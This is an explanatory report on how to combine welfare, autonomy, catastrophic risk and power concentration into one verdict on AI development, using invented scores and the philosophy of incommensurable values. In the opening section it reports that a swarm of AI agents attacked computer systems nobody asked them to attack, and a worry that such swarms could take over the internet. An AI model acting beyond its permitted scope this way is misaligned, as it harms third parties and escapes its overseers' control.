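# Combining welfare, autonomy, catastrophic risk and power concentration into one verdict on AI development

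## Why one verdict on AI development needs a rule for combining outcomes

A verdict on AI development is an overall judgement on an option, such as a law, the release of one model or a path the whole industry could take. People who reach such verdicts want lives to go well, people to run their own affairs and no catastrophe to happen, and most also want no small group to end up ruling everyone else. These outcomes share no common unit, so reaching a single verdict requires an aggregation rule, which combines an option's standing on each outcome into an overall judgement. Impact assessments use such rules, and so do AI developers when they decide whether to release a model, though often nobody writes the rule down.

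In an interview with Politico in October 2026, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, gave a verdict of this sort when asked how his view of AI regulation differed from that of Dario Amodei, who runs the rival company Anthropic. Altman said the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for the benefits of AI and for people having agency, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the 'bad things'* (2026). He would refuse a deal that ended all major hacks, scams and misuse if it severely restricted access, since he expects people to do far more good than harm with the technology. But he said the world should not accept catastrophic risks.

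Altman also counted a loss besides hacks and scams. He said tight restriction would shut people out of power and of the control over the future that they should have. He said he understood the view that AI is so dangerous that one laboratory should hold it and share out the gains, but he called this "a completely unacceptable trade-off" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*). An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company's proposed rules apply only to frontier models, the most advanced ones. The reply concerns how much access the rules would take away, not how much that access is worth.

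Three weeks before the interview, Amodei had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly. One reason was that AI had begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI, which could advance too fast for anyone to control. The other was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that behaved no better could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thought that spending an extra year or two on making AI systems reliably do what people intend could greatly reduce the danger.

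He acknowledged that delay has downsides. He wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and that his father died of a disease for which a cure came only a few years later. He also considered who would hold power, arguing that a country that declines to build AI may leave it to authoritarian states.

Altman backed Amodei's call for a slowdown the same day, and *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported it as a call from both men, so their dispute is not one of fast against slow. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pre-training of its next model, the first large stage of building it, until at least January. He also announced an experimental 14-day wait before the company uses any model that advances the frontier for research into more capable ones. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman,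 proposed limits of their own within hours, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). Both sides want the benefits of AI, fear a catastrophe and worry about who will hold power. Much of their remaining disagreement is about how much of one thing to give up for another. Altman has complained of people who would "trade off a lot of liberty for safety", a remark that SiliconANGLE took to be aimed at Amodei, but neither man has said how much of one he would give up for the other.

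### The four dimensions and the kinds of verdict

In this report, a dimension is a kind of outcome that counts in the verdict. Four dimensions cover most of what Altman and Amodei were arguing about.

Welfare is how well people's lives go: their health, their income, how long they live. Amodei's cured diseases belong here.

Autonomy here means people's ability to direct their own lives and institutions, which is close to what Altman calls "agency". It never refers to an AI system working without supervision, which is how engineers often use the word.

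Catastrophic risk is the probability of a disaster on the largest scale, for example from loss of control over AI systems or an engineered pandemic.

Power concentration is the degree to which a few people, firms or states can decide for everyone else.

Loss of autonomy and concentration of power can each occur without the other, although they are easy to confuse and Altman's remark about people shut out of power and control does not separate them. A single laboratory with a monopoly on advanced AI might leave everybody free in daily life while keeping the means to end that freedom at any time. A dozen rival firms, none of them dominant, might each steer their own users' choices so skilfully that few people direct their lives in any serious sense.

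Verdicts also come in different kinds, all of which appear in the autumn's dispute. A ranking puts options in order. OpenAI ranked two options when it wrote that it would sooner never build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) than build it in a way that surrenders humanity's control of its future, a line quoted in Faisal's *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (2026). A score measures how good an option is on some scale. Altman's claim that people will do "orders of magnitude" more good than bad is a rough score, a large positive balance with no figure attached. A decision on acceptability determines whether an option may go ahead. Amodei has proposed a regulator that would make such decisions, modeled on the US aviation authority and with power to block or reverse the release of an AI model that falls short on public safety.

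The differences matter because one kind of verdict does not always imply another. Anyone with scores can rank the options, but nobody can recover the scores from the ranking alone. Neither establishes whether the best option is good enough to proceed with, since an option can rank first even when all of them are bad. A test of acceptability may pass every option or none, in which case it does not determine which to choose.

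Many aggregation rules use weights. A weight is a number that says how much a given change on one dimension counts against a given change on another. In the simplest case the rule multiplies each dimension's score by its weight and adds up the results:

verdict = (*a* × welfare) + (*b* × autonomy) + (*c* × safety) + (*d* × spread of power)

If *c* is twice *a*, a loss of 10 points of safety cancels a gain of 20 points of welfare. A rule like this is compensatory, meaning that enough gain on one dimension makes up for any loss on another. The alternative is a limit, a level on one dimension that an option must meet however well it scores on the others.

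Altman combines compensatory reasoning with limits. He expects harm from hacks and scams but thinks the good will outweigh it. On catastrophe and human control, he sets limits that no amount of cured disease would justify crossing. This is coherent, and many careful people think the same way. But it works only if somebody says where the "bounded risks" he would accept end and catastrophic ones begin. His description of bounded risks as ones "that we understand" is a start, but it doesn't set a numerical threshold.

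### Three ways of developing AI

An invented example makes it possible to watch a verdict change while the facts stay put. It has three options.

- **Fast**: many developers race one another, with little to hold them back.
- **Single**: one central project builds advanced AI, and nobody else does.
- **Paced**: developers coordinate and go more slowly.

Each option has a score from 0 to 100 on each dimension, and higher is always better. Catastrophic risk is therefore scored as safety from catastrophe, and power concentration as spread of power.

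| Option | Welfare | Autonomy | Safety from catastrophe | Spread of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 90 | 60 | 30 | 60 |
| Single | 70 | 40 | 80 | 10 |
| Paced | 40 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

The safety scores represent probabilities of catastrophe of 7% for Fast, 2% for Single and 3% for Paced. Each score is 100 minus ten times the percentage, so the scale ends at zero when the risk is 10%.

All these numbers are invented, not estimated from real data, and a reader who finds the 7% too high or the 40 too low can change it and redo the sums. The numbers do fit a story, though. Fast gets 90 for welfare because the cures arrive soonest, and 60 for spread of power because rivals keep one another in check. OpenAI argues in *People must remain in control of the future*, its post of 30 November, that competition among real companies "helps prevent a concentration of power". Single is the safest because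 a lone project has nobody to race, but the lack of rivals also means it gets only 10 for spread of power. Paced loses welfare with every year of delay but gains autonomy because the public has time to deliberate, which is one of the benefits Amodei hopes slower progress would bring.

None of the three exactly describes a company's position. Amodei's plan resembles Paced, but Altman endorsed the call to slow down, and Anthropic has not asked for Single. A firm also cannot choose Paced on its own. Anthropic can take the first step of Amodei's plan alone, by giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. The next steps are common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democracies, and then an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments. Those steps need other people's consent, and some forms of coordination between companies need government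 support because they are legally difficult. In the meantime, a company can argue for Paced while operating under something like Fast. In November 2026, a group found that Anthropic was developing its AI systems twice as quickly as the year before, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026).

Before using weights or limits, it helps to check whether one option dominates another, meaning it is at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one. Suppose a sloppier version of Fast scored 80, 60, 20 and 50. Fast dominates it, because Fast is equal on autonomy and better on everything else, so people with very different values could agree to reject the sloppier version.

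Among the original three options, each beats each of the others on at least one measure. Fast beats Single on welfare, autonomy and spread of power, but loses on safety. Fast beats Paced only on welfare. Single beats Paced on welfare and safety, but loses on autonomy and spread of power. Moving from Paced to Fast gains 50 points of welfare and loses 10 of autonomy, 40 of safety (four percentage points more catastrophe risk) and 10 of spread of power. The table alone is not enough to decide whether that trade is worth making.

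The verdict therefore depends on the rule for combining the scores. Adding the four scores with equal weights puts Paced first with 250, ahead of Fast with 240 and Single with 200. Counting welfare double puts Fast first with 330, against 290 for Paced and 270 for Single. If the rule instead rejects any option with more than a 2.5% risk of catastrophe, only Single passes, and Altman finds that arrangement unacceptable. Raising the limit to 5% lets Paced pass as well. Adding a second limit, that spread of power must reach at least 30, then rules out Single. If the second limit is combined with the original 2.5% limit, no option passes.

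None of these rules is silly, and nobody had to touch a single score to get from one winner to the next.

### Missing units, missing facts and clashing values

People may find a choice like this one hard because the outcomes have no common unit, because the facts are uncertain, or because they disagree about values. People arguing about AI constantly switch between these problems, which does some harm because what helps with one is often useless for another.

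Welfare and the spread of power have no common unit. Even someone who knew every fact about the three options, and had nobody to argue with, would still have to judge how much welfare makes up for a given loss in the spread of power, because no measurement could tell her. Philosophers call this problem incommensurability, the lack of a common measure. The encyclopedia entry *Incommensurable Values* explains that the lack can be mild or severe. In the mild case, someone may be sure that oatmeal is a better breakfast than cereal but have no idea how much better, so she can make an ordinal comparison but not a cardinal one. In the severe case, neither option is better, and they are not equally good either. A missing unit therefore doesn't prove that nobody can rank the options. Philosophers still dispute whether options as unlike as Fast and Single can be ranked, and some explain the hard cases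 by vagueness or by parity, a proposed fourth relation beside better, worse and equal.

Many philosophers treat a comparison as involving two things and the respect in which somebody compares them. Two careers can be easy to compare for financial stability but impossible to compare for the sense of purpose they bring. Fast is plainly better than Single for welfare and plainly worse for safety. Comparing them "overall" is harder because the word names a respect without specifying what it includes.

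Uncertainty about the facts is a different problem, and evidence can reduce it. Suppose better research showed that Fast carried a 2% risk of catastrophe instead of 7%. Its safety score would rise from 30 to 80, matching Single's, and since Fast already leads on the other three dimensions, it would dominate Single. This would settle the choice between those two without anyone changing their values or specifying weights. The choice between Fast and Paced would remain unsettled because Paced would still lead on autonomy and spread of power.

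Catastrophic risk is easy to misread because it is itself a probability. The 7% is the chance of a catastrophe, and in real life it would also be somebody's shaky estimate of that chance. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that the size of the risk depends on how developers build AI systems and how societies govern them, and he rejects the picture of AI development as a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. If he is right, a verdict has to compare the risk of each option, as in the table, rather than rely on a single figure for how risky AI is.

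Options can also seem incommensurable when they do have an order but people don't know enough to see it. Some philosophers think this happens often. As a rough test, ignorance was the problem if learning the missing facts would make the choice easy, but not if the choice would stay as hard as before.

People who agree on all the facts can still disagree about values. Two people can accept every number in the table, yet one chooses Fast because people are dying now of diseases that AI could cure, and the other chooses Paced because she will not accept an extra four percentage points of risk to everyone's future. Both may be certain of their choice, and neither may find the outcomes hard to compare. Converting all four dimensions into dollars would not resolve their disagreement, because they would disagree about how many dollars each outcome is worth.

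Most real disputes mix factual claims with value judgments. In November 2026 Axios reported that some Anthropic employees had come to expect that humanity will safely hand over authority to superintelligent systems, while others would fight to keep control. Lotz describes that thinking as hotly contested. Amodei pushed back on the reporting and rejected the idea that humans should surrender free will to AI. Whether a handover would be safe is a factual question, and OpenAI's post disputes a similar claim on the grounds that even a perfectly aligned system may be beyond human control if it is vastly beyond human understanding. But even if the handover were completely safe and left everyone healthier and richer, someone who values autonomy for its own sake would see an enormous loss, while someone who values it only for its effect on welfare would see none, and no safety test could show either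 of them to be mistaken.

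## Whether unlike outcomes can be ranked against each other

Someone can know every number for Fast and Paced and still be unable to say which is better overall. Philosophers have a short argument against the explanation that the two are equally good and she could toss a coin without losing anything. They disagree about which explanation should replace it.

### The small improvement argument

The best-known example comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz. A person could succeed as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither career seems better. If the two were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would have to be better than the musical one, and it doesn't seem to be. Ruth Chang, in her *Introduction* to a 1997 collection of essays, adds just ten dollars to the clarinettist's salary. Hardly anyone torn between the two careers would think that this made the musical one better.

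Chang's general form of the argument, which *Incommensurable Values* sets out, runs as follows:

1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. Therefore A is not better than B, not worse than B, and not equally good.

Let A be Fast, B be Paced, and A+ be Fast+, a version of Fast with a welfare score of 91 instead of 90, perhaps because one cure arrives a little sooner. Premise 2 holds because Fast+ dominates Fast. Suppose somebody judges, after careful thought, that neither Fast nor Paced is better, and that the extra point does not make Fast+ better than Paced. If Fast and Paced were equally good, Fast+ would be better than Paced, because it is better than Fast. She denies that Fast+ is better than Paced, so on her view Fast and Paced are not equally good.

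A small improvement to either option breaks a true tie. If a weighted sum counts welfare 1.2 times as much as each other dimension, Fast and Paced both total 258, but Fast+, with one more point of welfare than Fast, totals 259.2 and wins. People who feel torn between Fast and Paced are usually not facing a true tie. Many would stay torn even if one option gained five points of welfare.

If all three premises are true, Fast and Paced are incommensurable in the severe sense. (Chang uses the word only for the lack of a common unit.) But premises 1 and 3 rest on someone's judgement, and several philosophers think that the judgement is mistaken or that people misdescribe it. Others accept the premises and argue about how two options are related if neither is better and they aren't equal.

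### Better in what respect?

All the premises have to use "better" in the same respect. Chang calls this respect the covering consideration and thinks that no comparison makes sense without one. It must also apply to both things being compared. *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability* gives the example of rotten eggs and the number nine, which can't be compared for tastiness because numbers can't have a taste. Chang calls such pairs noncomparable and thinks they raise no problem for choice, because no real decision ever depends on comparing them.

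People ask whether AI development is "going well", and it is fair to wonder whether that phrase supplies a covering consideration at all.

"Going well" might only be shorthand for a list of welfare, autonomy, safety and spread of power. *The case for comparability* (Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl, 2022) gives the example of two books, *Reasons and Persons* and *The Lord of the Rings*. If the first is more edifying and the second more entertaining, then neither is "at least as edifying and entertaining" as the other. Nothing deep about the value of books follows from this. In the same way, if "going well" is a list, then one option goes at least as well as another only when it is at least as good on every dimension, which leaves dominance as the only rule for ranking options. Fast and Paced then go unranked merely because each is better than the other on some dimension.

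But people seem to mean more by "going well" than a list of scores. Suppose one option scores 90 on all four dimensions, and another scores 91 for welfare and 5 for the other three. Neither dominates, yet almost everyone would readily say that the first had gone better. This suggests that "going well" names one thing to which the four dimensions contribute, much as originality, insight and clarity contribute to philosophical talent in one of Chang's examples. The phrase is loose, however. One speaker may mean going well for people alive today and another may mean going well for everybody who will ever live, and they could give opposite verdicts without contradicting each other. Anyone who gives a verdict on AI development therefore needs to say whom it has to go well for, and over what period.

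People who cannot rank two options may also be tempted to switch to a different question. Chang imagines a piano competition judge who must award the prize for musical talent, cannot compare the two finalists, and so awards it for delightful phrasing. The loser can reasonably complain that the judge has judged a different competition. The same complaint applies to someone who cannot rank Fast and Paced by how well things go, and so ranks them by probability of catastrophe because it can at least be expressed as a number.

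### Incomparability, parity and rough equality

Raz accepted the small improvement argument and concluded that the two careers are incomparable, meaning that no positive relation of value holds between them. A positive relation is one that specifies how two things compare, not merely how they don't. The argument leads to incomparability only if we assume that "better", "worse" and "equally good" are the only positive relations. Chang calls that assumption the Trichotomy Thesis and rejects it.

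Chang uses an analogy to show that the thesis needs a defence. Someone who recognises only "better" and "worse" might find that neither of two identical bowls of ice cream is tastier and conclude that they can't be compared. He has overlooked a third relation, equality, and one could try to convince him that it exists. Chang thinks that most philosophers make the same mistake about a fourth relation, which she calls parity. Her example is Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither is more creative, and their work is too different for them to be exactly equal in creativity, but it would be strange to say that no positive relation holds between them.

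Her main support for this is the chaining argument. It starts with a sculptor so bad that Mozart is plainly more creative, followed by a series of sculptors, each slightly more creative than the last, ending with Michelangelo. Chang holds that a small difference in one dimension cannot make two very different things incomparable if they were comparable before. Mozart is comparable with the bad sculptor, so he is comparable with the next one, and so on up to Michelangelo. Since the small improvement argument has ruled out the usual three relations between Mozart and Michelangelo, there must be a fourth.

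The invented example fits this pattern. If Fast's welfare score were 40 instead of 90 and its other scores stayed the same, Paced would dominate it, so the two would certainly be comparable. The welfare points can then be restored one at a time. If no single point can make the two incomparable, Paced is still comparable with Fast after all fifty are restored.

Critics have attacked the chaining argument, and Luke Elson asked in the title of one paper whether it is a sorites, the paradox in which removing one grain never turns a heap into a non-heap, yet removing enough grains does. Similarly, fifty steps that are each harmless can do harm together. The example with Fast also shows that the argument depends heavily on the covering consideration. Paced stops dominating at the first step, when Fast's welfare goes from 40 to 41. For someone who treats "going well" as a list, that one point does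 destroy comparability and Chang's principle is false, but the principle is much more plausible if "going well" names a single thing.

James Griffin and Derek Parfit proposed something similar to parity, which they called rough equality. In Parfit's example, two poets and a novelist compete for a literary prize. Neither the First Poet nor the Novelist is worse than the other. The Second Poet is slightly better than the First Poet, but it need not follow that he is better than the Novelist. Parfit thought that some comparisons are imprecise in themselves, and would remain so even for someone who knew all the facts and whose concepts were not vague. Chang denies that parity is a blurred kind of equality, but according to *Incommensurable Values*, Parfit's notion is too elusive for anyone to be sure how far it differs from hers. Options that are roughly equal in this sense can still differ by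 a lot, and the choice between them can be important. Even if Fast and Paced were roughly equal, choosing Fast would still add four percentage points to the risk of catastrophe.

Wlodek Rabinowicz offers an account of parity that is easier to apply. On his account, one thing is better than another if everyone is rationally required to prefer it, and two things are on a par if it is rationally permissible to prefer either. This would suit the dispute over Fast and Paced, since two sensible people could read the same table and prefer different options. By counting the possible combinations of permitted and required preferences, Rabinowicz arrives at 15 value relations, compared with Chang's four, though he admits that other considerations may rule some of them out.

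Rough equality and parity both suggest that the options are in the same general region of value, so a big enough improvement in one would make it better than the other. Some hard cases may not be like that. *Incomparability and the Huge Improvement Arguments* argues that some options with both a positive and a negative feature are, overall, neither positive nor negative nor even fairly neutral. Fast, with its early cures and its 7% risk of catastrophe, might strike some people this way. They might be unable to say whether it is good at all, let alone better than Paced.

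### Ignorance and vagueness

Donald Regan thinks the argument fails at premise 1. On his view, one of the three ordinary relations always holds, and the cases philosophers use are too difficult for anyone to be confident that neither option is better. So a careful person can say only that she doesn't know how the two careers compare.

Chang replies with the example of a philosophy department choosing between Eunice, a metaphysician, and Janice, an ethicist. The committee reads everything both have written, collects opinions from across the country, argues at length and concludes that neither is the more talented philosopher. Its members are not saying that they need more information. Chang grants that Regan could insist they are mistaken, but the more often careful people reach such conclusions, the harder it is to dismiss all those conclusions as errors.

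Regan's view is more persuasive in real disputes about AI than in the invented example. The table fixes all the relevant facts about Fast and Paced, so anyone who suspects a hidden ranking must suspect a hidden fact about value, and it is hard to see what research would uncover it. In real disputes nobody has figures as good as those in the table, so Regan's answer would often be a fair response to a confident claim that neither a fast nor a slow path is better.

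Vagueness offers another way to resist the argument. "Bald" has borderline cases that counting hairs doesn't settle, and "better" may have them too. Suppose the meaning of "going well" allows a point of welfare to count for anywhere from 1 to 1.5 times as much as a point on the other dimensions. Paced wins by 250 to 240 at the low end of that range and Fast wins by 285 to 270 at the high end, so neither is definitely better. Fast+ isn't definitely better than Paced either, because Paced still beats it by 250 to 241 at the low end. But if Fast's risk of catastrophe were cut from 7% to 5%, its safety score would rise to 50 and it would win across the whole range.

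So vagueness predicts the observation that the small improvement argument relies on, that a small improvement fails to settle which option is better although a large one can. Its main attraction is that it does this without a new value relation. On this view, premise 3 is slightly misstated, because we are only entitled to say that Fast+ is not *definitely* better than Paced.

John Broome goes further and argues that vagueness leaves no room for incommensurability. He relies on his "collapsing principle": if it is false that *y* is better than *x*, and not false that *x* is better than *y*, then *x* is better than *y*. He compares this to a pair of scales, on which the slightest advantage makes one side go down.

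Versions of Fast can be ordered by safety, with the most dangerous worse than Paced and the safest better. Someone who believes in incommensurability puts a zone in between, where it is false that Fast is better and false that Paced is better. Since "better" is vague, this zone should have a blurred upper edge, where it is neither true nor false that Fast is better. But it is still false there that Paced is better, so the collapsing principle implies that Fast is better, and these versions are not borderline cases. An incommensurable zone therefore cannot have blurred edges. Broome thinks the blurring is undeniable, so he rejects the zone.

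Dorr and colleagues, who share Broome's suspicion of incommensurability, give a counterexample to the collapsing principle. A sculptor is soldering a bronze crown onto a bronze statue, and it is indeterminate whether the crown is part of the statue yet. The original bronze is certainly not heavier than the statue, and the statue is certainly not heavier than the original bronze and the crown together. Applying the principle to each of these facts gives the absurd result that the statue is heavier than the original bronze but lighter than the bronze with the crown, as if only some of the crown had become part of it.

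Chang objects that the image of scales only makes sense for things with a cardinal measure, such as weight, and few people think all values have one. Carlson (2004), in *Broome's argument against value incomparability*, also finds the principle dubious and the argument unconvincing. These objections show that incommensurability and vagueness could both exist, but a person can still think that vagueness alone explains the hard cases.

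A better objection is that people can settle a vague case by stipulation, but not a hard comparison. If a man is borderline bald, one can stipulate a definition of "bald" and move on. But if a government declared a point of welfare to be worth 1.3 points of safety and concluded that Fast was better, which weight to use would still be a real question. Chang has argued along these lines that hard comparisons are not borderline cases. Dorr and colleagues reply that "good career" is plainly vague too, and that people find its borderline cases no easier to settle by stipulation. That seems right, and it means we cannot use the feeling that a question is substantive to distinguish parity from vagueness.

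### Whether "better" always gives an answer

Dorr and colleagues also make a positive case based on how comparative words work. They defend Comparability, the principle that if two things can both be assessed for some quality, at least one of them has at least as much of it as the other. This would rule out both incomparability and parity.

Part of their evidence is that nearly everyone immediately accepts the inference from "Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's" to "Kyle's paper is better." If papers could be incomparable, this inference would sometimes lead from a true premise to a false conclusion.

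Another argument uses a principle called Strong Monotonicity, which says that if one thing is good and another is not, the first is better. Versions of Fast can be arranged in a line from dreadful to excellent, each slightly better than the one before. If the small improvement argument works for Fast and Fast+, it should work anywhere along the line, so each neighbouring pair should have some rival that is incomparable with both members. But somewhere on the line, a version that is not good stands next to one that is. If the rival for that pair is good, it is better than the version that isn't. If the rival is not good, the good version is better than it. Either way, the rival cannot be incomparable with both. One could claim that incomparability vanishes at the boundary of "good", but the same reasoning applies to "very good", "extremely good" and so on, so the claim would need many more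 exceptions.

They think people hear "not" loosely in the small improvement argument. Someone may say that a man is not bald but also not *not* bald, and everybody understands that he is a borderline case. They suggest that "Neither career is better, and they aren't equal" is the same kind of remark. They also note that the argument's supporters often hedge here, writing that one "might claim" or "rationally judge" that neither is better, instead of simply asserting it.

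The small improvement argument also depends on the logic of "better", since it assumes that whatever is better than one of two equals is better than the other. Anyone who trusts ordinary usage for that assumption needs a reason to distrust it on whether cured diseases and dispersed power have a common ranking, even though it may seem odd for grammar to decide that question. The dispute is still open. *In defense of value incomparability* (Risberg and Carlsson, 2024) responds to the arguments from Strong Monotonicity and defends the possibility that some things are incomparable.

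If Comparability is true, then either Fast is at least as good as Paced or Paced is at least as good as Fast. This helps less than one would hope. Dorr and colleagues think that in hard cases it is vague which of the two is true.

### Goods that people refuse to price

Some philosophers think that people make certain goods incommensurable with others by valuing them in the right way. Raz considers someone who is offered a large sum of money to leave his spouse for a month. He would probably be indignant, and Raz thinks he would have good reason to be. In his view, being a companion to someone is partly a matter of regarding companionship and money as incommensurable. A person who would name a price shows that he isn't capable of that kind of relationship, though he hasn't made an error of reasoning.

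Elizabeth Anderson reaches a related position from a different theory of value. She thinks that a judgement comparing two goods is neither true nor false unless the comparison serves a practical purpose, and often it serves none. Ranking all works of art by their intrinsic merit, for example, would in her view be stupid. When someone can save her dying mother only by giving up a friendship, people ordinarily consider what she owes to her mother and her friend rather than which is worth more.

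The idea applies easily to AI. A citizen might say that a free people does not treat self-government as something to trade, and that anyone willing to give it up for enough cured diseases has stopped valuing it properly.

Chang replies that Raz's account seems to make incommensurability relative to the person, so that friendship and money could be incomparable for one person and comparable for her neighbour. Chang also finds it hard to believe that somebody who judges a friendship to be worth more than a dollar has lost all her friends by doing so. Perhaps friends ought not to make such comparisons when deciding how to act, but that does not settle whether the comparison is true. Against Anderson, she argues that people sometimes do need to compare the goods in question, and that two goods can be comparable without sharing a common property.

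Chang's most telling reply is that the reluctance to compare is asymmetric. Weighing friendship against cash sullies the friendship, but nobody feels that it sullies the cash. The refusal to compare them therefore seems to imply a ranking in which friendship is "emphatically" better, whereas incomparability would mean that neither is better. Altman's rejection of a single laboratory looks like the same kind of ranking, since calling a trade unacceptable places one side firmly below the other.

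Refusals of this kind are easy to confuse with trumping. Griffin says that one value trumps another if any amount of the first, however small, is worth more than any amount of the second, however large. He counted this as a form of incommensurability, but it leaves no gaps in a ranking. If safety trumps everything else, Single comes first with 80, Paced second with 70 and Fast last with 30, and raising Fast's welfare score does not change the order. In a milder version, which Griffin calls discontinuity, *enough* of one value outranks any amount of another. Raz rejected trumping for companionship because it would mean that everyone who chose money over a companion had acted against reason.

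### Chang's argument about AI systems

Chang later applied her theory to the design of AI in a talk at Oxford on 13 February 2025, which Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* summarises. She argues that AI designers make two mistakes about human values. First, they assume that a system can pursue a value by pursuing a measurable stand-in for it, as when a hiring program tries to find the best candidate by looking for CVs that resemble those of existing staff. Second, they assume that, of any two options, either one is better or the two are equal.

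The second mistake arises when a system has several goals. Designers often give each goal a weight, look at a sample of the results and adjust the weights until the results seem acceptable. Such a system can pick A, pick B or declare a tie, but it cannot represent A and B as on a par. Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* reports Ruth Chang's view that most current AI systems assume one option must be better or the two must be equal. It mentions fair sentencing and healthcare allocation as decisions for which people increasingly use AI. In an interview, Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), she said that "our entire landscape of normativity is wrong" because ethics, law and economics all rest on the same assumption.

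According to Chang, people in such cases either commit or drift. Someone who commits to a life with Harry makes him the best partner for her, although until then he was on a par with Tom and Dick. If she drifts into life with him instead, he remains on a par with them. A machine could predict her commitment but could not make it for her. Chang concludes that AI systems should recognise hard choices and hand them to people.

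Stephen Downes, who writes about education and technology, objects that deep learning systems weigh many complex possibilities, just as people do. He also asks which human values Chang has in mind, since he sees no clear answer. His point about complexity doesn't fully answer hers, because a system can consider a thousand things and still reduce them to one number. Developers commonly train language models with a reward model, which gives each answer a single score, so for any two answers, either one scores higher or they tie. But a finished chatbot can still write that neither of two options is better, so its answers to users need not reflect that assumption.

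Applying Chang's account to Fast and Paced, rather than to Harry, raises a larger difficulty. Chang describes an agent who changes what she has reason to do by committing herself, but the choice between Fast and Paced would bind billions of people, most of whom have committed to nothing. It is unclear whose commitment could make Paced the better option for all of them. A company or government that claimed to commit on their behalf would be using the kind of power that the power concentration dimension is meant to measure.

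### What each reading implies for a verdict

A person who has to report on Fast and Paced should write different things depending on which reading is correct.

| How Fast and Paced are related | What a sound verdict would be | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| One is better, but nobody knows which | A best guess, with the doubt stated | Evidence or further thought |
| It is vague which is better | Neither is definitely better, with the weights that favour each | A more exact meaning for "going well" |
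| They are on a par or roughly equal | Either is a defensible choice | A large improvement in one, or, for Chang, a commitment |
| They are incomparable | No ranking | A different covering consideration |
| One dimension trumps the rest | A complete ranking | A change in the scores on that dimension, or in another if they tie |

Incomparability has the most awkward consequences, at least if Chang is right that a choice can be justified only if some positive relation holds between the options. Other philosophers think a choice is justified as long as the chosen option is not worse than the alternative.

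An evaluator can test whether two options are tied, without first settling the philosophical questions, by slightly improving one and comparing them again. If the improved option is now clearly better, the two were very close to equal, and a coin toss would have been a fair way to choose. If it is still not clearly better, calling the original options "equally good" is wrong. Reporting only their scores, such as 250 and 240, is also wrong, because readers can't tell that a small and equally reasonable change in the weights would reverse the order. The test can't distinguish parity from vagueness, and possibly nothing can.

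The choice of reading also affects how people should regard those who disagree with them. If Fast and Paced are on a par, two people who study the same table and choose differently may both be reasoning well. If one future is better but nobody can tell which, one of the two people has chosen the worse future.

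## How each outcome is turned into a measure

The scores for Fast, Single and Paced are invented. A real verdict would need scores from sources such as surveys, expert panels or counts of computer chips. These sources produce different kinds of numbers, and arithmetic that works for one kind can give meaningless results for another.

### Scale types

Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, gave the usual way of telling these kinds apart. He asked in what ways all the numbers on a scale can be changed while leaving the scale just as useful.

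On an ordinal scale, only the order matters. The Mohs scale gives minerals a hardness from 1 to 10, and any other ten rising numbers would do as well. On an interval scale, differences matter too. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit means multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32, which keeps equal differences equal. But the zero is only a convention, so 60 °C is not twice as hot as 30 °C, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* points out. A ratio scale has a real zero, and the only harmless change is to multiply everything by a constant, as in going from inches to centimetres. In symbols, the permitted changes to a number *x* are:

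- ordinal: any function that preserves order
- interval: *ax* + *b*, with *a* above zero
- ratio: *ax*, with *a* above zero

Probabilities are stricter still. They form an "absolute" scale, on which no change at all is harmless.

The safety scores in the example are rescaled probabilities of catastrophe. The differences between them are meaningful, but the ratios aren't, because zero was set at a 10% risk by choice. An option that scores 40 has half the score of Single, which scores 80, but its risk is 6%, three times Single's 2%.

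People most often go wrong when they take averages. Suppose three people rate the control they would have over their lives as low, medium or high. For Fast, one answers low and two answer high. For Paced, all three answer medium.

| Numbers for low, medium, high | Average for Fast | Average for Paced | Higher average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2.33 | 2 | Fast |
| 1, 4, 5 | 3.67 | 4 | Paced |

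Both sets of numbers preserve the order, and the answers give no basis for choosing between them. The median avoids the problem because it is "high" for Fast and "medium" for Paced whichever numbers are used, but it does not reflect how the third person fares.

Stevens knew that psychologists averaged ordinal data all the time, and he did not want to outlaw the practice because it often led to fruitful results. But he warned that such averages are wrong to the extent that the gaps between neighbouring points on the scale are unequal. So it would help to know how unequal the gaps are in practice.

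### Welfare

Surveys measure life satisfaction by asking people how satisfied they are with their lives, usually on a scale from 0 to 10. In *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025) asked people in the US and the UK to place sliders on a line to show how far apart the eleven answers felt. They then scored the unevenness from 0, for equal gaps, to 1, for a scale on which a single gap takes up the whole range. The average was about 0.17, so people treat the gaps as nearly equal.

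They also reproduced 73 economics papers on wellbeing. If the answers show only a ranking, relabelling them can reverse the sign of about 60% of the estimates, so that something that seemed to raise satisfaction now seems to lower it. If the gaps between answers are only as uneven as people reported, the share falls to about 25%, and to nearly zero for the statistically significant estimates on which the papers based their conclusions.

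The sizes of effects are less reliable than their directions. In a large US dataset, compensating someone on the median income for the misery of unemployment takes about $226,000 a year, if the gaps between points on the life satisfaction scale are equal. If the gaps are mildly uneven, the figure could be anywhere from $186,000 to $312,000. Weights depend on sizes like these, so this uncertainty makes them harder to set. Life satisfaction can be treated as roughly an interval scale, which is good enough to show whether an option helps but not to show reliably how much.

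It also leaves out length of life. A cure that gives someone twenty more years need not raise the average answer at all.

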